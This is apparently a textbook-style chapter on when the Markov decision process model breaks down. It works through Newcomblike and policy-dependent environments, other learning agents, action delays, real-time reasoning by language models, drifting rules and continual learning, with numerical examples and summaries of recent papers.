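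An agent can also learn the consequences of its actions by sometimes taking each one at random, as long as it can't predict when it will do so. After taking the $10 a few times, it would find out what the bill is worth. But this shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly. The result may be different if others can predict that it will take the action regularly.

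## Checking whether the environment responds to the policy

In an MDP, the policy affects the environment only through the agent's actions, so it makes no difference whether others can predict the agent. With the policy written into the formula, the assumption is that

P(s′ | s, a, π) = P(s′ | s, a) for every policy π,

and the same for the reward. An environment that breaks this rule is policy-dependent. A predictor that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice breaks it, and so do people who change their habits once they know what rule a system follows. Other agents that learn from dealing with the agent can break it too.

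*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the careful days probably turn out better. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers may cut in more often, which makes trips longer and removes some of the safety benefit. Random assignment can expose hidden causes of an action, but here it only measures the effect of driving carefully for a day, and the company running the fleet needs to know what happens if its cars always do.

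Bell and colleagues model such cases with a Newcomblike decision process, an MDP in which the transitions and rewards may depend on the policy as well as the state and action. They expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of what happens on a road, for example, depends just on what the car does.

### A repeated Newcomb problem

The model is named after a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In a repeated version, the agent faces two boxes each round and takes either the first box alone or both. The second box always holds 1. Before each round, a predictor reads the agent's policy and puts 10 in the first box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking that box alone. Otherwise the first box is empty.

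Taking the first box alone earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 1. The policy as a whole therefore earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 1) = 1 + 9p.

| Probability of taking one box | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 1 more on average than taking one. A Q-learner therefore estimates a higher value for taking both boxes and does so more often. This lowers p, which reduces both averages by the same amount, so the difference between them remains 1. The learner ends in the top row, earning 1 per round, while an agent that always took one box would earn 10. The Bellman optimality equation fails here because the best policy never takes the action with the higher value.

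The result depends on whether the predictor reads the agent's policy or foresees its action. If it foresaw the action with 90% accuracy, taking one box would earn 9 on average and taking both would earn 2. A Q-learner would learn these averages by trial and error and take one box, and an ordinary MDP would describe its rewards. Bell and colleagues consider the version where the predictor reads the policy more realistic for AI, because a program can choose at random while anyone with its source code knows the probabilities.

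The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use the same payoffs with a predictor of accuracy α, which fills the first box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. When α = 1 this is p, and when α = 0.5 it is a coin flip. The policy then earns

11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p,

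so always taking one box is best whenever α is above 0.55.

Their agent found the best policy at every predictor accuracy they simulated. It is designed to choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome when it can't assign probabilities to its hypotheses. But in this test it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't face that uncertainty. It succeeded because it compared whole policies instead of single actions.

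### Which policies a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is strongly ratifiable, but always taking one box is not, because an agent with that policy would get 11 by taking both just once.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a learner of action values settles on a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner eventually picks the actions it rates highest and that its ratings become accurate. If the final policy included an inferior action, accurate ratings would place that action below another, and the learner would stop choosing it. Q-learning's ratings become accurate if the environment changes continuously with the policy and the usual conditions on step sizes and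 exploration hold. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that stopped exploring early could keep taking one box, because it might never find out that taking both pays more.

A ratifiable policy can be poor even without a predictor. Suppose the recycling robot has no battery limit, searches on a share x of its steps, and waits on the rest. Staff who see it constantly start taking their cans to the kitchen themselves, so a search earns 3 − 2.5x, while waiting earns 1. The only ratifiable policy is to search 80% of the time. Searching then earns 1, the same as waiting, so the robot does no better than if it always waited. If it searched 40% of the time, each search would earn 2 and the average reward per step would be 1.4. But a learner at 40% would notice that searching earns twice as much as waiting and would search more.

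The best policy may also have to be random, which is never necessary in an MDP. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the man will be. Surviving earns 10 and dying earns 0. If the man stays with probability p, he earns 20p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. This policy is ratifiable, but many learners can't settle on it. An ε-greedy learner takes the action it rates highest except when it occasionally explores, so it never chooses the two cities with equal probability.

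Every environment that changes continuously with the policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. Bell and colleagues built a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. A softmax learner, which chooses highly rated actions more often, tends to move away from that policy whenever it comes close. They prove that if its randomness shrinks to zero, such a learner almost surely never settles on a policy. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always uses the learner's probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between the actions in longer and longer cycles. They conjecture that learners never settle in this game.

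Learners sometimes find the best policy. If dying in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0, that policy is to flee with probability 2/3, and softmax learners reliably found it when their randomness decreased slowly enough.

Performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws the same distinction in different terms. Each policy π induces its own MDP, with transitions P_π and rewards r_π. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the MDP it induces. It is performatively optimal if its return in that MDP is at least as high as the return of any other policy in the MDP that the other policy induces. In the Newcomb problem, taking both boxes is performatively stable and has a return of 1, while taking one box is performatively optimal and has a return of 10.

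A company that repeatedly deploys a policy, collects data and computes the best policy for that data is looking for a stable policy, but it can fail to find one. According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the existing guarantees need strong limits on how much the environment changes when the policy does. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for pursuing only stable policies and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

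### Whether taking both boxes is a mistake

Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it causes, and hold that taking both boxes is right. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has already filled the first box or left it empty. If the box is full, taking both earns 11 instead of 10, and if it is empty, taking both earns 1 instead of 0. On this view, agents who take one box end up richer because the predictor offered them more, and each still gave up 1 by leaving the second box.

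This is a good argument about a single choice made after the prediction, but it doesn't apply to choosing a policy before the prediction, because the policy affects what the predictor puts in the box. A programmer who accepts causal decision theory could still write a program that takes one box. The repeated problem is closer to the programmer's situation than to the single choice, because each time the learner changes its policy, it changes the contents of all later boxes. If it switches from taking one box to taking both, it gains 1 per round and loses 10.

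The calculations above show that the value of an action under a fixed policy differs from the value of adopting a policy. Q-learning estimates the first, so a modeller who wants the second needs another method. The calculations don't settle whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable, and philosophers still disagree about this.

### How information about the policy reaches the environment

A modeller can sometimes remove policy dependence by adding to the state. Suppose the predictor can't read the agent's program, so it fills the first box with a probability equal to the share of the last ten rounds in which the agent took one box. If the state includes the last ten choices, the Markov property holds and the policy has no further effect. Taking one box gives up 1 in the current round but adds an average of 1 to the first box in each of the next ten rounds. With γ = 0.9, those additions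 have a total discounted value of 5.86, so an ordinary Q-learner with this state can learn to take one box. A causal decision theorist would also take one box, because here the choice causes the later gains.

This works only if the agent is patient enough. If the predictor used the last hundred rounds, taking one box would add only 0.1 to each of the next hundred boxes. With γ = 0.9, these additions are worth 0.90 in total, less than the 1 the agent gives up by not taking both boxes, so the best policy would be to take both.

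Adding the agent's past choices to the state doesn't help if the environment has access to the agent's program. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in a hypothetical situation. In such an environment, two agents with identical histories could receive different rewards because they would behave differently in a situation neither has encountered.

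A modeller can test for policy dependence by keeping each policy in place long enough for others to notice it, then comparing the results of the same action in the same state. If the robot searches 40% of the time in one office and 80% in a similar office, the average search earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Switching between the two rates at random every day in one office would hide the effect, because the staff would respond to the average rate of 60%. Swapping the two offices' policies later would help rule out other differences between the offices as the cause. The test can still miss a response to policies that the modeller never tries.

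### The MDP that one agent faces among others

The usual model of several agents is a stochastic game, also called a Markov game. The agents share one set of states, but each has its own actions and rewards, and the next state depends on all their actions. For two agents, the transition function is P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) and the first agent's reward is R₁(s, a₁, a₂).

If the second agent follows a fixed policy π₂(a₂ | s), the first agent faces an ordinary MDP. We get its transitions and rewards by averaging over the second agent's actions:

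P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

r₁(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) R₁(s, a₁, a₂).

In the induced MDP, the second agent's behaviour is part of the first agent's environment. Any policy the first agent follows produces the same sequences of states and actions with the same probabilities, and has the same expected return, in the induced MDP as in the game. This requires the second agent's choice to depend only on the present state. If the second agent also remembers earlier steps, or learns during play, the modeller has to include its memory in the state.

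Suppose two recycling robots share an office. A robot that searches alone earns 2, one that searches at the same time as the other earns 0.5, and waiting earns 1. If the second robot searches with probability q, a search by the first earns 2 − 1.5q on average. The first robot should therefore search when q = 0.2, because searching earns 1.7, and wait when q = 0.8, because searching earns only 0.8. If the second robot learns to search more often in this way, the first robot's best action changes from searching to waiting, even though the rules of the game stay the same. An ageing battery would also make the first robot's MDP drift, but by changing the rules.

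If the second robot learns from what the first one does, this drift also makes the environment depend on the first robot's policy. If the first robot always searches, the second earns only 0.5 from searching and learns to wait. The first robot then earns 2 per search, partly because its own searching taught the second to wait.

### How long a learned routine lasts

*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) derives limits on this drift. Let D be the largest change from one episode to the next, in any state, in the probability that the other agents give to any set of joint actions. Then no transition probability in the induced MDP changes by more than D, and no expected reward changes by more than 2D times the largest possible reward. For example, if q rises from 0.2 to 0.3, D is 0.1, and the expected reward for a search falls by 0.15, which is within the limit of 0.4.

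Malenfant uses these limits to study how long a routine stays useful. In a game where agents have to open a door, nearly every successful attempt may include finding the key, reaching the door and opening it, in that order. The coverage of such a pattern is the fraction of successful episodes that contain it. If c₀ is the initial coverage, p₀ the initial probability of success, N the number of steps in an episode and D₁, D₂, … the changes in the other agents' policies, then the coverage after E updates is at least

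c₀ − N(D₁ + … + D_E) / p₀,

provided that the total drift N(D₁ + … + D_E) is less than p₀c₀. The division by p₀ is there because a small change in all episodes can be a large change in the successful ones when success is rare.

Suppose the first agent succeeds half the time, an episode has ten steps, and 95% of successes contain the pattern. If each update changes the other agents' policies by at most 0.0001, at least 80% of successes will contain the pattern for the next 75 updates. Halving the maximum change per update doubles the number of updates this guarantee covers. The pattern may last much longer, even forever if the other agents stop learning. The bound assumes that the first agent follows a fixed policy while someone measures how many of its successes contain the pattern, and it doesn't ensure that the agent can still carry out the routine.

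In a small corridor game where Malenfant could calculate the coverage exactly, the pattern's lifetime was almost perfectly inversely proportional to the other agent's learning rate. This confirms the mathematics in a case that fits its assumptions. Malenfant then tested whether falling coverage gives early warning of failure, scoring each warning signal by its average precision, which is 1 if the signal ranks every coming failure above every non-failure.

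| Study | Coverage-based signal | Comparison signal |
|---|---|---|
| Control task, 64 runs | 0.592 | 0.355 (trend in reward) |
| Recognising digits with changing cues, 64 runs | 0.384 | 0.345 (reliance on the cue) |
| Foraging with a learning partner, 8 pairings | 0.971 | 0.743 (trend in reward) |

In the control task, an agent that changed its behaviour when the coverage signal gave a warning earned 0.994, compared with 0.460 for one that never did. Malenfant fixed the design of the first two studies in advance, but neither involved other agents that learn. The foraging study did, but its planned signal scored only 0.526, worse than the trend in reward. The 0.971 comes from a different signal that Malenfant chose afterwards and tested on the same eight pairings. The experiments therefore support coverage as a warning signal in general, but provide little evidence on whether it works when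 other learners cause the drift.

### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

If other agents are predicting the agent, an accurate model of them has to include their beliefs about it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose an agent that includes itself in what it predicts. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible environments and updates them after each observation and reward. The embedded Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible universes, each of which generates the agent's own actions as well as its observations and rewards. It therefore also updates its beliefs after each of its own actions. If it gives universe λ the probability w(λ) after history h, then taking action a changes this probability to

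w(λ) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in that universe and ρ(a | h) is its average over all universes, weighted by w. Universes in which the agent was likely to take that action become more probable.

This matters when other agents resemble the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that the other player will make the same choice with probability 0.9 because the two run similar programs. An ordinary agent that treats the two choices as independent expects the other player to cooperate half the time, so it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and defects. The embedded agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that the other player will cooperate.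 It values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates.

An agent that chooses actions this way follows evidential decision theory, under which the best action is the one that would be the best news about the world. The embedded agent would also take one box in the Newcomb problem if it believed that agents who take one box usually find it full. A causal decision theorist would again object that the choice doesn't affect the other player or the contents of the box.

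Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions become accurate if it initially gives the true universe a positive probability. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its initial probabilities. The researchers construct idealised agents that meet the condition, even when several of them predict one another.

Like an ordinary agent using its model of the environment, the embedded agent chooses an action by computing the probability of each observation and reward given the history and the action, and then planning with those probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues concede that it is trivial to build an ordinary agent that behaves identically, by giving it the embedded agent's predictions as its only model of the environment. In the example, this agent would believe "if I cooperate, the other player will cooperate with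 probability 0.9". They also show that the two kinds of agent behave alike if the embedded agent's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the environment.

They reply that the beliefs still differ, because the ordinary copy is certain about its environment while the embedded agent is uncertain which universe it is in. This can change behaviour if the agent explores by Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. But an agent that simply maximises its expected reward makes the same choices in both cases. An MDP that uses the history as its state can describe such an agent, embedded or not.

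However, the probabilities in that MDP would not predict the effects of intervening on the agent's action. If an experimenter replaced the agent's output with "cooperate", the other player would still cooperate only half the time, because the forced choice would not be evidence about its program. The embedded agent can also make the same mistake as the agent that avoided the right-hand path because going right was a sign of damaged circuits. Meulemans and colleagues require it to give every action a positive probability, which prevents division by zero but not this mistake.

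## Setting the time step and checking that the rules stay fixed

An MDP assumes that the state of the world doesn't change while the agent chooses an action. This holds in chess, but in an office people come and go while the recycling robot decides whether to search or wait. The modeller therefore has to decide how much real time each step represents and what happens in the world while the agent is choosing. The modeller also has to check that the transition and reward functions are the same at every step.

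### The length of a step

The discount factor γ applies once per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. Suppose each of the robot's steps lasts a minute and γ = 0.9. A reward ten minutes away then counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full value. If an engineer cuts the step to six seconds and leaves γ alone, the same reward is 100 steps away and counts for about 0.003%. To give the reward its original weight, the engineer has to increase γ from 0.9 to its tenth root, which is about 0.99.

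Some actions also take longer than others. A semi-Markov decision process is an MDP whose actions can last different lengths of time. If an action takes k steps, the agent discounts whatever follows it by γᵏ, and the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, k | s, a) ( r(s, a, s′, k) + γᵏV(s′) ),

where the sum runs over next states and durations, and r includes all the reward from the action, discounted to the moment it began. The process is only "semi" Markov because the Markov property has to hold just at the moments when the agent chooses. Halfway through a recharge, what happens next may depend on how long the robot has been on the charger, but the robot has no decision to make then.

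Durations can change the best policy. If a recharge takes two steps instead of one, recharging is still the best action when the battery is low, and the low-battery state is worth 13.83. If it takes three steps, the same policy is worth 11.72 from a low battery, while searching in both states is worth 13.09, so the robot should search in both. A model that counted every recharge as one step would still give recharging as the best action.

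Bradtke and Duff (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, adapted Q-learning and related algorithms to semi-Markov problems. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, used the same mathematics for "options", policies that an agent follows for a while before choosing again. For example, "go to the charger" is an option that involves many commands to the wheels. A modeller who treats this option as one action has built a semi-Markov process and needs to record how long the action takes.

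### Actions that take effect late

If the robot's commands reach its wheels several steps after it gives them, its position is no longer a sufficient state, because two robots in the same place may have different commands still waiting to take effect.

The usual repair is to add the pending actions to the state. If the delay is m steps, the new state is

(s, a₁, a₂, …, aₘ),

where a₁ to aₘ are the commands that the agent has given but that have not yet taken effect. This is an ordinary MDP again. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits the result to Bertsekas in 1987 for late actions and to Altman and Nain in 1992 for late observations, where the agent has the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since.

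The repair greatly increases the number of states. With 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 5 steps, the enlarged model has 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 states, and with a delay of 10 steps it has more than 100 million. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) prove in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* that the number of rounds policy iteration may need grows in proportion to the number of states in the enlarged model.

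Many of the new states are redundant, however. On a grid without walls, a robot ends up in the same square whether it has "left, right" or "right, left" pending. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, merge enlarged states that lead to the same belief about where the agent is now. They prove that in a deterministic environment, this loses nothing and leaves no more states than there were without the delay, so the 102,400 shrink to at most 100. In a random environment, two enlarged states rarely lead to exactly the same belief, so Lee and colleagues merge states whose beliefs are close and bound the resulting loss of value.

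Derman and colleagues avoid the large table in another way. Their algorithm learns to predict the next state, applies that prediction to each pending action in turn, and chooses a new action for the state predicted at the time it will take effect. In 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps, the algorithm did better than both a learner that ignored the delay and one that used the enlarged state.

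But no choice of state can make late information fresh. In an example from the same paper, the world has two states and moves from one to the other with probability p at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. With a delay of m steps, the best policy that looks only at the present state earns an average of

(1 + (2p − 1)ᵐ) / 2

per step. For p = 0.9 this is 1 without a delay, 0.90 with a delay of one step, 0.66 with five and 0.51 with twenty, which is hardly better than guessing. The pending actions don't help because they have no effect on the state. If p = 1, the world alternates perfectly and a delay costs nothing. So the cost of a delay depends on how predictable the world is over that delay.

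### When the world moves on while the agent computes

Delays can also come from the time the agent takes to choose an action. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) contrast the usual setup, where the agent and the world take turns, with one where both move at once. The agent has exactly one step to choose its next action, and during that step the world responds to the previous one. The state is therefore a pair (s, a) of the world's state and the action now in force. The new action replaces a in the pair and affects the world only in the next step. Ramstedt and Pal prove that this setup is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a one-step delay, so MDP theory still applies.

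Learning algorithms may still perform worse in real time. Ramstedt and Pal ran Soft Actor-Critic, a popular algorithm for controlling simulated robots, on turn-taking and real-time versions of the same tasks, and it did worse on the real-time versions. They expected this because the learner needs two updates instead of one to connect an action with its reward. An algorithm they designed around the pair (s, a) outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both settings.

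One recommendation is to make the step about as long as the agent takes to decide. A shorter step can create a long queue of pending actions. If a decision takes one second, the step lasts a fifth of a second and the agent begins a new decision at every step, five actions are always pending. With four possible actions, the queue can hold 1,024 different sequences for every state of the world. With one-second steps there are only four, but the agent can't change its action within the second.

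Decision time matters for language models that reason at length before they act. One referee, in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019), doubted the need to account for it because most methods could choose an action within milliseconds, which is a fair point about small control networks.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of game, including Snake and Tetris. The models played the same tasks with the game paused during each decision and with the game running while their previous action stayed in force. GPT-6.1-sol, a language model, took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, a model that scores a list of permitted choices, took about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Jev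 averaged 13.51.

In one of the paper's Snake games, the snake moves every 0.667 seconds, so it would move about 28 times during a 19-second response. Even Jev was sometimes too slow. In one game, turning left was safe when the program read the board, but Jev took 0.824 seconds to answer. The snake had moved down a square by then, and the turn killed it.

The comparison covers only two models and ten test tasks per game, but GPT-6.1-sol did worse in all six games when the games kept running, even though its skill was the same in both conditions. Speed wasn't enough either, since the fastest model answered in 0.25 seconds and averaged 7.42, while the best model took 0.82 seconds and averaged 16.62. Pan and colleagues raised Jev's average to 24.19 by letting GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it.

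An agent can also learn how long to think. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced a test in which the world moves on after a language model has produced a set number of tokens (word fragments), so the results don't depend on the computer's speed. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of clock to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and on Frogger, where a frog crosses a busy road. If the model hadn't chosen an action when its tokens ran out, the game moved on without one.

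A version trained in a world that waited lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. The table shows the reward in Snake as Schneider and colleagues added their changes one at a time:

| Training | World moves every 200 tokens | Every 100 tokens | Every 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| World waits for the agent | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| World moves during training | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
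| Agent also sees changes while it reasons | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Clock also speeds up gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The third row fits the theory of delays, since a model that gets no new observations until it acts is reasoning from outdated information. Fresh observations helped a lot at 200 tokens but only a little at 50. These results come from one small model and two games, so the size of the gains may differ for other agents.

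Thinking is now one of the actions in the model, because with each further token the agent lets the world move on in exchange for a better decision later. An MDP can describe this if its state includes the agent's unfinished reasoning, but a model that contains only the positions on the board leaves out the agent's choice between thinking further and acting.

### Where drift comes from

Once the clock is right, the rules may still change, and either P or r can drift without the other.

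Suppose the transitions drift because the robot's battery ages, so that a search leaves it high with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. The best policy is still to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, but its value from a high battery falls from 18.35 to 15.75. Now suppose the battery is sound but the rewards drift because the staff switch to mugs, and a search that doesn't end in a rescue earns 0.5 instead of 2. The best policy is now to wait in both states. A modeller who cares only about the robot's behaviour could ignore the first change but not the second.

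The agent's own learning can also make a quantity drift while the environment stays fixed. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) studies a method that estimates how likely it is that each action preceded a given outcome. Suppose an outcome follows action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2. If the agent chooses between them with a coin flip, A precedes 80% of the outcomes. If it learns to choose A nine times out of ten, A precedes 97%. The 80% estimate is then out of date, although P has not changed. Schubert found that the estimator was hard to keep accurate while the policy was also learning, and that giving it the current policy as a starting point helped. Other agents that learn also cause drift, as with the two robots that share an office.

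Apparent drift sometimes comes from a missing piece of the state. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate phone apps. The apps change independently of the agent, which is real drift from its point of view. But a full reset of the phone takes several minutes, so their system only returns to the home screen between tasks, with an occasional full reset. Files from one task may still be there in the next, and resetting the phone can't take back a social media post. The same tap may therefore have different results on Monday and Tuesday because of something the agent did on Monday. A state that included what the agent left behind would account for this without any change in the rules.

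### Putting the change into the state

Adding a variable to the state also works when the rules really do drift, if the drift follows a pattern. Boyan and Littman (2000) added continuous time to the state of an MDP and found exact solutions to problems such as planning a journey by public transport, where the value of reaching a stop depends on when the next bus leaves. With time in the state, the rules no longer change, because the bus has left by 9:05 every day.

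Including the time of day in the state works because each time recurs daily. If the yield of a search depends on the hour, the robot can use 48 states, one for each combination of the 24 hours and two battery levels. If the modeller adds the date and year, the robot sees each state only once and can't reuse what it learns. Using the full history as the state causes the same problem.

If the world switches between a few conditions that the agent can't see, the modeller can add a hidden mode and have the agent track the probability of each condition. Suppose a search finds cans with probability 0.9 in a busy mode and 0.1 in a quiet one, and the mode changes with probability 0.05 after each search. After a long run of successes, the robot's belief that the office is busy is about 0.94. One failed search lowers it to 0.64 and a second to 0.20. The belief changes this quickly because the robot's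 model already includes the success rate for the quiet mode.

But the robot has to learn those probabilities from offices that have switched between busy and quiet many times. If the company moves out, the robot will keep predicting that the staff will come back, because its model has no mode for an empty building.

### Averaging and tracking

When the pattern of change is unknown, the agent can still forget old data. Learning algorithms of the kind described so far update an estimate q after each payoff r by

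q ← q + α(r − q),

where α is the step size. If α is 1/n after the nth payoff, q is the plain average of all payoffs. If α stays fixed, recent payoffs count for more, and the estimate tracks the current payoff.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 for 1,000 steps and then 0. After 100 more steps, the plain average of its rewards is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. An estimate that moves a tenth of the way toward each new reward has fallen to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If another action always gives 0.5, an agent that uses the plain average will take about 1,000 steps to switch to it and lose about 500 in reward. An agent that uses the second estimate will switch after 7 steps and lose 3.5.

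When nothing changes, a tracking estimate is less accurate than a plain average. Suppose the payoff at every step is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After 1,000 steps, the plain average typically differs from the true value of 0.5 by about 0.016, and the tracking estimate by about 0.115. More data doesn't reduce the tracking estimate's error because the estimate depends mostly on the last few dozen payoffs.

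The usual proofs that Q-learning converges require step sizes that shrink towards zero. This schedule is wrong for an environment that drifts, because the agent becomes slower to notice changes the longer it has been learning. The agent also needs to keep trying actions it has given up on, or it will never find out if an action that stopped being rewarded is being rewarded again.

### Detecting a change

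An agent or modeller can also watch for a change and discard the older data when one is detected. One standard method is the cumulative sum test. Suppose searches used to succeed 90% of the time and we want to know if this has dropped to 50%. We start a score at 0 and, after each search, add the natural logarithm of the result's probability under the new rate divided by its probability under the old rate. A failure adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, and a success subtracts 0.59. If the score falls below 0, we reset it to 0.

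The score tends to fall before the change and rises by about 0.51 per search afterward, so a limit of 5 triggers an alarm roughly ten searches after the change. The test guarantees an average of at least e⁵, or about 148, searches between false alarms. Raising the limit to 10 increases that average to more than 22,000 searches but roughly doubles the time it takes to detect a real change.

To check that the rules stay fixed, the modeller should compare results over time for the same action in the same state. A robot's total daily reward is a poor test because it also changes when the robot improves its policy. Even in the better comparison, a detected change does not identify its cause. For example, if searches yield less because the robot now searches in the afternoon, the modeller should add the time of day to the state and keep the morning's data.

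### How much change a guarantee allows

No learner can do well if the rules may change completely at every step. Theoretical guarantees for changing environments therefore often assume a limit on the total change, B, the sum of how far the expected payoffs move at each step. They compare the agent with one that always knows the current rules.

A rough calculation shows why the total change, B, matters. Suppose the agent averages its last w payoffs over a run of T steps, and the change is spread evenly. Lengthening the window reduces the random error in the average, which is about 1/√w, but increases the error from out-of-date payoffs, which is about wB/T. The two errors are equal when w = (T/B)^(2/3), and each is then about (B/T)^(1/3).

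With a million steps and a total change of 1, the best window is about 10,000 steps and the error is about 0.01. With a total change of 1,000, the best window shrinks to 100 steps and the error grows to 0.1. If the total change B grows in proportion to the number of steps T, the error persists however long the agent learns. Malenfant's bound on how long a routine stays useful also required the total drift to stay below a limit.

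Such guarantees cover the worst case and can be far too pessimistic when the world changes in a regular pattern. If a payoff switches between 0 and 1 every ten steps, the total change over a million steps is about 100,000 and the estimated error is 0.46, which is almost useless. Yet the pattern repeats every twenty steps, so an agent that counts to twenty can predict every payoff exactly.

### Agents that are too small for a fixed world

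So far the reason to keep adapting has been that the world changes. Richard Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver argued in 2007 that tracking can also be better in a world whose rules are fixed. Khurram Javed and Sutton gave a general reason in 2024, which they called the big world hypothesis. As Lewandowski and colleagues summarise it, an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, and should instead keep updating an approximate one. (Their own version of the hypothesis concerns an agent simulated inside its environment.)

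A robot that can store only one number shows the effect. It works in an office with two wings, spending 100 steps in each in turn. A search always yields 2 in the east wing and 0.5 in the west, and nothing about the office ever changes. The best fixed prediction of the yield is 1.25, which is always wrong by 0.75, so its mean squared error is 0.56. If the robot instead corrects its prediction by a tenth of the error after each search, the prediction is wrong by 1.5 at the start of each new wing, but the error soon shrinks, and the mean squared error is 0.12.

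A robot that could store two numbers and tell the wings apart would make no errors, and it could stop learning. Tracking helps this robot because its state is too small, so a designer who can enlarge the state may prefer to do that instead. The big world hypothesis is the claim that real agents can never have a large enough state, because the world always contains more than they can store. This is plausible for an agent that uses the internet or walks around a city, but false for one that plays noughts and crosses.

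Researchers have also tried to define precisely when an agent should never stop learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates a 2023 definition by Abel and others. The definition starts with a set of base agents, called the agent basis, each of which behaves in a fixed way. A learning rule is a function that selects a base agent for each history, so we can describe a learning agent as switching between base agents. The agent stops learning if it settles on one of them for good. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never settle.

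In the two-wing office, if the base agents are all the fixed predictions, the tracking robot moves between them forever. If we allow only robots that store a single number, and the best of these also keeps changing its prediction, the problem is continual. If we instead let the robot store two numbers and see which wing it is in, and the base agents are pairs of predictions, the best robot settles on (2, 0.5) and the problem is ordinary.

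We therefore have to choose the basis and the permitted agents before we can use the definition to classify a problem. If we put the tracking rule into the basis, the tracking robot counts as settled from the first step, although it behaves exactly as before. So the definition is useful for stating a claim about continual learning precisely, but not for determining whether an agent "really" learns forever.

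### Whether learning should have an end

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticised the dogma that learning ends once the agent finds a solution, and suggested thinking of learning as adaptation. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that this leaves adaptation undefined and look to evolution for a definition.

Hamidi and Deacon describe two processes of adaptation. One improves performance on a known objective, as reinforcement learning does. The other produces variety without any objective. Organisms move into new niches where they face less competition, and they change their surroundings, which in turn changes what helps them survive. They also need only be good enough to survive, not the best possible. Evolution has produced many ways to fly instead of converging on one. Hamidi and Deacon cite theories that similar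 selection occurs among patterns of activity in the brain, which would allow a single animal to adapt in this way during its lifetime.

The argument is right that an MDP leaves out the discovery of new kinds of action, since the modeller lists the states and actions in advance. But the paper is conceptual and reports no experiment in which a learner with a given task does better by following both engines. Its authors also accept that optimisation works very well when the objective is well defined and the states are known.

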